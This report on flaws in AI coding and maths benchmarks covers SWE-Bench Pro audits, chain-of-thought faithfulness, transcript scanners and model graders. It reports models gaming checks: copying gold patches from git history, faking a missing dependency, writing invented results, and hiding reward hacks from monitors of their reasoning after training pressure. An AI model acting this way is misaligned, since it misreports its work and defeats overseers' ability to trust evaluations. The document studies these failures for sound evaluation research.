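Researchers outside OpenAI found similar signs. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models recalled file paths from SWE-bench Verified up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for files from elsewhere. *BenchChecker* (2026) identified contaminated tasks and recalculated the ten best systems' scores without them. Overall scores fell by up to 11.8% of their value, but scores on tasks rated at one to four hours of work fell by more than 20%. This could mean models rely more on memory when a problem is hard. However, only about 40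 of the 500 tasks are in that group, so a few passes can change the figure a lot.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic instead screened its tests for signs of memorisation and left the suspicious tasks out of its headline figures for Claude Opus 4.7.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its makers at Scale AI (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) had tried to prevent both problems. They started from consecutive versions of a project, before and after a change, and had people rewrite each task's description. They also added a list of requirements based on the tests and, where needed, the names of the functions and classes that the tests use. A model attempting a task like pylint-4551 would therefore have been given the missing name. For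 the public tasks, they chose projects whose licences they expected to discourage AI companies from training on the code. The tasks were also larger, with gold patches averaging 107 lines across four files.

When SWE-Bench Pro came out, the best model solved 23.3% of the 731 public tasks. Eight months later the figure was 80.3%. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways.

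| Review | Tasks judged broken | Share of the 731 | Main fault: tests too lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents, with a researcher's final judgment | 200 | 27.4% | 4.1% |
| Five engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% | 9.4% |

The agents could run tests and explore each project, which helped them tell a real gap in the description from one that a programmer could fill by reading nearby code. The engineers formed their own view of each task before they saw the automated analysis. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

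Narrow and wide tests remained, although OpenAI now called them overly strict tests and underspecified prompts. Other descriptions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports an example from the OpenLibrary project in which the description asks for one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

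The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which check too little and let an incomplete fix pass. Engineers named this as the main fault in about 69 tasks, and the agents in about 30. This is probably partly because an overly strict test produces puzzling failures that an automated reviewer can investigate, while a lenient test produces only passes. The true number may be well above 69, because the filter also used failed attempts, in part, to choose which tasks to flag.

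SWE-bench Verified has the same weakness. It normally runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of the developers' tests on patches that had passed, and 7.8% of the patches failed. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote new tests aimed at unchecked code and plausible mistakes. These rejected about a fifth of the passing patches from the top 30 systems. The top system fell to fifth place, with its score dropping from 78.8% to 62.2%. Some of the new tests could be too narrow, a risk that Brand and Denain point out for any test written with the gold patch in view.

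METR's maintainers were even stricter, and would have rejected about half of the passing patches from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, even after METR adjusted for how strictly they judged human work. But their reasons ranged from poor style to failure to solve the problem, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many answers were wrong.

### Fixes copied from the project's history

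A model can also pass by finding the gold patch. Each task uses an earlier version of a project, and the fix is usually public. A program called Git keeps a history of every change to a project. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, the software packages for SWE-Bench Pro included the full history, with the solution in it. A model could read the solution there or, if it had internet access, download it from GitHub.

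Several evaluators caught models doing this. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found runs on SWE-bench Verified in which a model copied the human fix from the history. In Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, the coding company Cursor reports that one recent Claude model had retrieved the known fix in most of its successful attempts at SWE-Bench Pro. Scores for that model and for Cursor's own model fell sharply once the company sealed off the history and most of the internet. The Center for AI Safety describes the same behaviour in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* and has released a sealed version of the benchmark.

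A model that copies a fix may still be able to write one. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) reported that a leading model had copied solutions verbatim from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. Only the other 114 inflated its score, by almost 16 percentage points on a benchmark of 731 tasks.

It is harder to say whether a solution in the issue itself is a leak. *Cross-Context Verification* cites an earlier finding that for about a third of successful patches on SWE-bench, the issue or its comments contained the solution. Brand and Denain object that real bug reports often suggest a fix, so these tasks are realistic. The tasks are still a poor measure of whether a model can work out a repair for itself.

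### Scale AI's second version

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* is in effect the benchmark makers' reply, in which Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, concede most of the criticism. They reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours deciding whether the problems flagged by AI reviewers were real.

| Main reason for the change | Repaired | Discarded |
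|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Description gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Together these changes cover 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. Most of the difference comes from repairs to the grading software, many of which only stopped it from running the whole project's tests. The first four rows, which are closer to the faults OpenAI was looking for, add up to 212 tasks, or 29%. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two teams worked separately. However, many of the unstated requirements needed only a short addition and may not have misled every model.

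The engineers corrected task descriptions but did not rewrite tests to match them. If a test depended on an incidental detail of the gold patch, they discarded the task, because stating the detail would have given the solution away. They checked each correction by giving the new description to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch. The correction went into the benchmark only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. This directly checks whether the description contains enough information, without using a model to judge it.

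In one repaired task, a security scanner has to list the applications on a Mac. When the scanner could not read an application's name, the models' solutions used the folder name, "Sample.app", as the instructions implied, but the test required "Sample". No model solved the original version. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems in the comparison solved it. Of 27 corrected descriptions that Dan and colleagues examined, 18 belonged to tasks that every earlier system had failed. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.

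The new version also cuts off internet access while a model works, removes the project's later history, and tests each patch in a fresh copy of the project. The fresh copy proved necessary because some models that could not download a piece of supporting software had made a fake one. Their patches passed where the fakes were present and failed in the fresh copy.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and at least one system solves each of them. The tasks are therefore solvable, but the tests may still be too lenient. Opus 5's score may also be slightly inflated, because it was one of two models whose failures the team examined to find faulty tasks, so tasks it failed were more likely to be repaired or removed. Dan and colleagues also acknowledge that the fixes are still public, so a model may remember one from training even if it cannot look it up.

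### The replacements

In July, OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. It did not name a replacement, but called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding systems in June, because some models were copying solutions from the project history. It switched to Datacurve's DeepSWE, which Epoch AI describes as 113 tasks written from scratch, with tests that check what a program does and leave open how the model writes it. Datacurve says that SWE-Bench Pro's tests wrongly passed 8% of attempts and wrongly failed 25%. Datacurve had a rival benchmark to promote, but its 25% figure is not far from what OpenAI and Scale AI found by counting tasks instead of attempts.

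Replacing SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE changed the index's ranking. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, had scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the index's other tests. After the switch, its overall score rose from 65 to 76, putting it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. Copying may account for some of the change, since Jain found that blocking access to known fixes generally lowered the scores of GPT models less than those of the newest Claude models.

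Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows that Cognition's FrontierCode replaced DeepSWE in the index in October, followed by FrontierCode 2.0 in November. The current version has 132 unpublished tasks, and its grading is meant to reflect whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. A patch scores zero if it fails any essential check and between 70% and 100% otherwise. Models may use the internet, but an attempt that looked up the original fix also scores zero. A model grader applies part of the marking scheme, so hidden tests no longer decide the whole score. Auditors will have to check the grader's judgments as well as the tests.

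## Whether the written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

If a chain of thought contains a complete proof, the proof establishes the answer whether or not the model relied on it, and a referee who checks the steps doesn't have to trust the model. The same text is much less reliable as a record of how the model found the answer.

A remark in a model's written reasoning is better evidence than the absence of one. GPT-5.2's chain of thought showed that it remembered a later version of Django, but a model that writes no such remark may still have remembered a fix. The mathematicians who read o3-mini-high's traces had the same difficulty detecting guesses that the model did not present as guesses. Many researchers nevertheless take chains of thought at face value. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treat them as a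 way to interpret the model.

### Google's training run

A trace that mentions no shortcuts is weaker evidence that the model took none if the model often takes shortcuts without mentioning them. An accident allowed Google to measure how often this happens, and it published the result in October 2026. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes whatever scored well more common. Developers try to discourage reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a shortcut. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes while it reasons.

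Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. To find shortcuts that the model had not mentioned in its chain of thought, Google looked for features of the finished solutions that are associated with reward hacking. These features became 26% more common during training, while words related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

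The 61% fall is in word use, and the number of shortcuts the model mentioned probably fell much less. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The shortcuts it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, and the ones it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but anyone tracking only its vocabulary would have thought it was giving them up.

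In a comparable run, after Google had excluded the reasoning from the penalty, hacking-related words stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, but it is only one pair of runs, and other training settings can also matter. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which models learned to exploit loopholes in a coding environment. The model's reasoning matched its actions in one run but not in the other, which included a KL penalty that discourages a model from drifting far from its starting point.

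Google's figures show how much a clean trace, one that mentions no shortcut, should reassure a reader:

odds of a shortcut after a clean trace = odds before × P(clean trace | shortcut) / P(clean trace | no shortcut).

If a model never writes about taking a shortcut it didn't take, a clean trace multiplies the odds of a shortcut by the silent share, which is the proportion of shortcut solutions whose trace doesn't mention the shortcut. A clean trace then divided the odds by about nine at the start of Google's run, but by less than three at the end. Suppose that a fifth of all solutions use a shortcut. The same clean trace lowers the probability of a shortcut from 20% to 2.7% with the silent share from the start of the run, and to 8.3% with the one from the end. If shortcuts also become 26% more common, the 8.3% rises to 11%.

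Google's count does not include shortcuts that appear in neither the solution nor the written reasoning. When a benchmark asks only for a number, the answer shows very little about how the model reached it.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported this pattern before Google did. Penalising a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour, but led the model to hide its intent. Keeping the penalty off the reasoning may not prevent this. In the toy environments of *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, penalising the final output for mentioning a certain form of cheating also removed the mention from the chain of thought.

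Similar accidents have affected released models. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several of them, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability, which is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect what a model is doing. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such exposure may do little damage, since the effect depends on what the grader rewards and how strongly, so Google's 36.4% can't be carried over to these models.

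### Slipping the answer into the question

The standard way to test faithfulness is to put a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's chain of thought mentions it. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues, added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. After a model had learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning, its chain of thought mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

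Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each type of hint. For a given question, every hint pointed to the same wrong option. When a model switched to that option, Young counted it as influenced and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. The table leaves out the sixth type of hint, which moved the wrong option to first place and rarely changed an answer.

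| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata list this option as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% |

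Overall, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that had influenced them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of active parameters hardly predicted it.

The rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its result in Anthropic's study, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the gap. Even on the same traces, a second procedure that began with a keyword search gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two procedures gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as acknowledgement, because a trace can mention the professor and then present the answer as the product of independent reasoning.

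Models may be least likely to mention the hints that help them. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is worrying for benchmark evaluators, who mostly want to know when a correct answer depended on help.

However, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than non-reasoning models did. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness to incompleteness, since a chain of thought can omit an influence and still be accurate about the steps it includes. Such omissions are still a problem for someone trying to rule out a shortcut, because the shortcut may be what was left out.

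### METR's reply

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) began by repeating an earlier Anthropic test. Anthropic gave a model a clue to the right answer on a question it had previously got wrong. If the model then answered correctly without mentioning the clue, Anthropic counted its reasoning as unfaithful.

However, a model can succeed on a second attempt without help. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions with no clues. Of the 52 it missed the first time, it got 16 right the second time. Anthropic's later study corrected for random guessing, but METR notes that the correction does not account for a model ruling out one or two options and guessing among the rest.

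METR therefore used mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and kept only those that the model had failed in all ten attempts. METR wrote 131 clues, some of which stated the answer outright, while others took work to decipher. One gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002, which comes to 4,056. METR also asked each model to decipher the clues without any written working, and classed a clue as requiring a chain of thought if the model almost never succeeded.

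It then applied two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one required the model to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed one also accepted a trace that showed every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is 7 + 8 × 2. A model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. This fails the strict test but passes the relaxed one, because the trace shows the calculation without acknowledging the clue.

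Models were unreliable under the strict definition, even with complex clues. Under the relaxed definition, METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 attempts with clues that required a chain of thought, and it was unsure about those three.

METR also tested whether a reader could spot the use of a clue without knowing there was one. The reader, OpenAI's o3, was given the problem, the chain of thought and the output, but not the clue. It detected 99.3% of the attempts that had used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that had not. Detection was about 99% even for clues that stated the answer, although models often failed to acknowledge these. An answer to a hard problem is suspicious if it has no adequate derivation, whatever the model says about it.

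The experiment was artificial in ways that may have made detection easier. The models ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, so METR instructed them to use the clues. The attempts without clues came from easier problems and different prompts, so o3 may have picked up on those differences. METR does not extend its conclusion to simple influences, such as agreeing with a user, which a model can act on without writing anything down.

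A raw trace reveals some shortcuts better than others. Extrapolating a formula from seven small cases takes several steps, as does a search carried out in text, and METR's results suggest that these steps will usually be visible. Recalling that Turbo the snail needs three attempts takes no such steps, and a model can easily write a plausible argument around a memorized answer. A trace that shows no shortcut is therefore weaker evidence against recall than against extrapolation or search.

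### From confession to detection

Most later tests have followed METR in measuring what a reader can detect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of them, and OpenAI has since released many for others to use, though some rely on private data. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) explains the intervention tests in the set. In these, the evaluator changes the model's input, measures whether its behaviour changes, and then checks whether a monitor (a second model that reads the reasoning) can infer the change. Other tests cover the model's process, such as which lemmas it used to prove a theorem.

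The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses these tests with 30 responses for each version of a prompt. Its metric, the squared geometric mean, multiplies the monitor's detection rate by the rate at which it correctly clears other attempts, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96.

Longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, so the Beam report compares models at similar output lengths. But length is a poor guide to which model is more faithful. In Young's data, GPT-OSS-120B had one of the shortest typical chains and the second-highest acknowledgement rate, while OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote four times as much and ranked tenth. Questioning the model afterwards may help more. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that giving the monitor a model's reasoning about follow-up questions improved detection.

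### What outsiders can read

All these tests need the raw chain of thought, but most leading developers show outsiders only a summary. This limits which models independent researchers can study. Young used open-weight models, and the Beam report used GLM-5.3-Flash for comparison partly because that model exposes its full chain of thought. Epoch AI's mathematicians could read o3-mini-high's traces only because OpenAI supplied them.

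A summary can omit the abandoned attempts and small calculations that would reveal a search or a guess, and readers can't tell from the summary alone whether the model or the summariser left them out. In Young's results, a rough keyword count found that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same data, finds this kind of divergence in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. Young describes it as suppression, but brevity may explain much of it, because final answers are short and the prompt asked only for a choice of option. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who reads only the final answer misses most of the disclosures.

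Raw traces can also be hard to read. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* quotes a passage from o3 that reads "they soared parted illusions overshadow marinade illusions". The post attributes this to pressure during training, but other researchers dispute that explanation. A reader who does not understand such a passage cannot tell whether it contains a step of the argument.

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, thinks messy reasoning can be a better sign than polished reasoning. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Schoen argues that garbled text suggests training put little pressure on the model to make its reasoning look good, while well-written reasoning may be a product of that pressure. Google's run gives this some support, since the traces looked better as the behaviour got worse. However, a garbled trace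 is still no more useful to someone checking a proof.

### Checks that do not rely on the model's account

Evaluators can use a trace to establish that an argument is sound and to find a shortcut that the model mentions or carries out in writing. But the model may take a shortcut without writing it down, so to rule that out, evaluators have to change something and see whether the result changes. For this reason, Anthropic's alignment researchers treat reasoning transcripts cautiously and also look at how a model's behaviour changes across nearby runs and ablations (runs with one element removed).

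The simplest experiment is to take away the suspected help, as Scale AI did when it blocked GitHub. This measures how much a model depends on the help, even if its written reasoning never mentions it. Such comparisons need repeated runs. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 15 of 30 attempts with a hint and in 6 of 30 without it. The hint then accounts for about nine of the 15 successes. An evaluator who expected the model to mention the hint in all 15 would wrongly count about six faithful traces as unfaithful.

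An evaluator cannot easily remove help that is in the model's memory, but can change the problem so that a remembered answer will be wrong, for example by asking about six points on the circle rather than five.

Researchers can also edit the trace and let the model continue from there. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased them. The answer depended on the text much more on some tasks than on others. If a model gives the same answer after most of its reasoning is removed, it probably did not need the removed part.

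This method could have helped evaluators understand the o3-mini trace that applied an unproved conjecture. An evaluator could replace the conjecture with a similar but false one and rerun the rest of the trace. If the final number changed to match, the model was calculating from the conjecture. If the number stayed the same, the model might have corrected the error or gotten the answer from somewhere else. Anyone with enough computing power can try this on an open-weight model, but the developer has to run the test or provide access for a model with hidden reasoning.

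## What it costs to read reasoning traces at scale

Someone has to read a reasoning trace before evaluators can check its argument or follow up a suspected shortcut, and traces are long. A trace of 100,000 tokens, for example, would be about 75,000 words, the length of a novel, and would take five hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading one such trace for each of FrontierMath's 338 problems would take 1,690 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. This estimate covers one attempt per problem by one model and doesn't include time to check the mathematics.

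Checking reasoning takes longer than reading it. First Proof needed thirty specialists for two days to referee 39 finished solutions, which are much shorter than traces. Agents, which are models that work through tools over many steps, can produce even more text. According to *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*, the record of one agent's attempt can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* cites evaluations that use between 100 million and a billion tokens per task. At 20,000 tokens an hour, reading even 100 million would take 5,000 hours.

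### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Running the models costs much less than paying people to read their output. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a Princeton project that tested nine models on nine benchmarks for agents. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and produced logs totaling 2.5 billion tokens. An average run therefore cost less than $2 and produced about 115,000 tokens, which would take nearly six hours to read. Reading all the logs would take one person more than sixty working years, although some of the text is probably repeated, because agents tend to resend earlier text each time they call the model.

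For the first reading, the team used a tool called Docent to have GPT-5 search 2,184 transcripts, a tenth of the total, from four of the benchmarks. GPT-5 answered six questions for each benchmark, such as whether the agent had broken an instruction, whether it had double-checked its result, and whether its success depended on a leak or a hack. GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens at the time, so asking one question about all 2.5 billion tokens would have cost about $3,100, plus the price of the answers.

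The search turned up several kinds of shortcut. On AssistantBench, which sets tasks that require web research, agents came across the answer eight times in a published copy of the dataset or in a paper, though they did not always use it. Other agents guessed, including one that needed ten years of snowfall data, found only some of the years and presented them as the full estimate. On CORE-Bench Hard, an agent has to rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and answer questions about the results. OpenAI's o4-mini looked up an axis label in the code instead of running it. DeepSeek V3 failed to get a script to work and then wrote invented numbers into the file.

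Reading the traces also exposed faults in the tests. TAU-bench simulates airline customer service, and its official agent first shows the model a few worked examples, some of which were tasks from the test itself. The team had to discard these runs, which had cost $1,000. Kapoor and colleagues think nobody would have caught the leak from accuracy scores alone. They are probably right, but comparing the examples with the test would also have revealed it, at almost no cost. On AssistantBench, agents had conflicting instructions for when they could not find the answer. The benchmark's instruction was to return a blank, while the instruction in the software around the model was to return some text and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models followed the second instruction, and the grader treated their explanations as answers.

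Some flags were uninformative. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, GPT-5 found a tool error in 98% of the runs that solved nothing and in all runs that solved at least one part. On AssistantBench, it found a broken instruction in 67% of failed runs but also in 45% of successful ones, so a broken instruction often does not explain the failure.

People checked GPT-5's flags for three of the questions, none of which was about shortcuts. They read between 31 and 49 flagged runs for each question and agreed with 87%, 94% and 100% of the flags. The team did not measure how many cases GPT-5 missed, because it is much harder to confirm that a long transcript contains nothing of interest. The search therefore shows that these shortcuts happen, but not how often.

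### Ten failures on CORE-Bench

Reading traces by hand takes much less work when there are few of them. In late November 2025, the Princeton team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, and got 78%. He also told the team about grading errors. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which the team posted on December 3, reports that they spent three days validating his results and raised the score to 95%.

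Changing the software added 36 points, and manual grading added 17. The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives the last two scores as 77.78% and 95.5%, which correspond to 35 of 45 tasks and 42 of 44. The team removed one task because its dataset was no longer online. Seven other failures must have become passes, but the post mentions eight misgraded tasks, so one may already have counted as a pass.

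Some of the errors came from the way the benchmark allowed for random variation. Its makers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval. By the usual formula for three runs, this is

mean ± 4.3 × s × √(1 + 1/3),

or about five standard deviations (s) either side of the mean. If the code gives the same number every time, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. An answer that differs in the last decimal place then fails. Other questions were vague enough that a valid interpretation counted as wrong. These faults were hard to notice when the best agents scored around 20%, since most failures were genuine.

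The corrections to Opus 4.5's score all came from reading its failures, which can only raise a score. A full review would also have included the 35 original passes, which could include shortcuts like o4-mini's. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* later found that on easier versions of CORE-Bench, the answer was often available in the plotting code or a results file, and that many answers came from small sets such as common colours. In one transcript, GPT-5.4 had to run three scripts and report the labels on a graph. It read the labels in the third script without running any of the scripts.

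### Docent and Inspect Scout

Docent comes from the research organisation Transluce. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains that a user writes a question, a model applies it to each transcript separately, and another step groups the results, for instance by cause. A word like "cheating" is too vague for this, so Transluce provides a way to turn it into a detailed procedure. The Princeton team, for example, defined a tool failure on AssistantBench as two or more consecutive failed attempts at the same action without changing approach.

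UK AISI worked with the developer Meridian Labs on a similar open-source tool, Inspect Scout. It runs scanners, small programs that process part of a transcript and return a label or a number. A scanner can search for a fixed text pattern or put a question to a model. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documentation lists a function for comparing a scanner's results with human labels. This validation is important because scanners are easy to write but hard to make accurate. The documentation also includes a short example of a scanner for reward hacking, which Meridian Labs warns is too simple for real use. NIST, the US standards agency, contributed to a joint guide that also makes validation part of the process.

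A scanner can find only what the log contains. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that even detailed logs may not hold enough evidence for the claims people base on them. If a log includes every command and its output but not the model's reasoning, a guess and a remembered answer may look identical.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* tested how much scanners miss. It built scanners for four faults, ran each with GPT-5.4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had people grade 742 transcripts from agent benchmarks. In the last three columns, a transcript counts as flagged if either model flagged it.

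| Fault | Caught by GPT-5.4 | Caught by Sonnet 4.6 | Caught by either | Clean transcripts wrongly flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer available to the agent | 70% | 42% | 75% | 20% | 37% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 45% | 61% | 13% | 30% |
| Answer easy to guess | 93% | 44% | 93% | 17% | 58% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 17% | 78% | 17% | 15% |

Many false flags came from misinterpreting the benchmark. CORE-Bench leaves software uninstalled so that the agent has to set it up, and GPT-5.4 often reported this as a broken tool. In a benchmark of customer conversations, it flagged the customer's messages as leaked information. The scanners also flagged nearly every transcript from a hacking benchmark, where looking for hidden information is part of the task.

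The figures are rough. People confirmed only ten cases of broken tools, so the 74% for GPT-5.4 has a confidence interval from 42% to 100%. The human graders could also see the scanners' output, which may have increased agreement between the two. The scanners were only lightly optimised, and one designed for a particular benchmark would probably do better.

### How far to trust a model grader

The easiest task for a model grader is comparing a final answer with the answer key. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, on 473 constructed answers, including numbers that were off by one and correct answers in a different notation. The model made three mistakes, all on empty answers.

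Real answers to difficult problems are harder to grade. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) revised a set of olympiad-level problems to produce Omni-MATH-2. They graded five models' answers to 4,181 of its problems with both Omni-Judge, which the original benchmark's makers had trained for the purpose, and the newer GPT-5 mini. The two graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and set aside 14 in which the problem or its answer key was faulty. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest.

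If the sample was typical, Omni-Judge was wrong on about 280 of the 338 disagreements. That is roughly 7% of GPT-5's answers, not 96.4%, plus any on which both graders made the same mistake. An error of that size can change the ranking on a benchmark where the best models score around 85%. Gemini 3 Pro came first when GPT-5 mini did the grading but not when Omni-Judge did. Omni-Judge scored it 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest quarter of the problems and 12.0 points lower on the hardest.

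Omni-Judge's usual fault was failing to recognise that two expressions were equal. One problem asks for the smallest possible value of a sum over all orderings of the numbers 1 to n. The key gives the answer as another sum,

min(n, 1) + min(n − 1, 3) + … + min(1, 2n − 1),

while GPT-5 gave n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. For n = 4, the key gives 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and GPT-5's formula gives 20/3, which also rounds up to 7. The two agree for every n, but Omni-Judge rejected the answer because one expression involved rounding and the other did not.

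A more capable grader can still be wrong if it is instructed to trust the key. Another problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs but omits others, such as 9 and 2, where mn − 1 = 17 divides m² + n² = 85. GPT-5 described all the pairs, but GPT-5 mini marked its answer wrong because it did not match the key. On 28 problems with a missing picture, GPT-5 correctly replied that it did not have enough information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

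Judging an argument is harder than checking whether an answer matches the reference. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to assess 888 model-written proofs that experts had already marked. Most of the proofs were of university-level results. The last column counts a rejection only if the model's explanation also agreed well enough with the experts' account of the error.

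| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

If half of a set of proofs were invalid, 39% of the proofs Opus 4.8 accepted at these rates would be invalid. The figure for an ordinary set is probably lower, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which repeated checks by a model had given mixed verdicts.

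Their own grading system accepts a proof only if eight passes all accept it, which makes a lenient grader much stricter. If Opus 4.8's passes were independent, eight of them would catch 98% of the invalid proofs but also reject a quarter of the valid ones. In practice, a model that overlooks an error once is likely to overlook it again, so eight passes would catch fewer invalid proofs than that.

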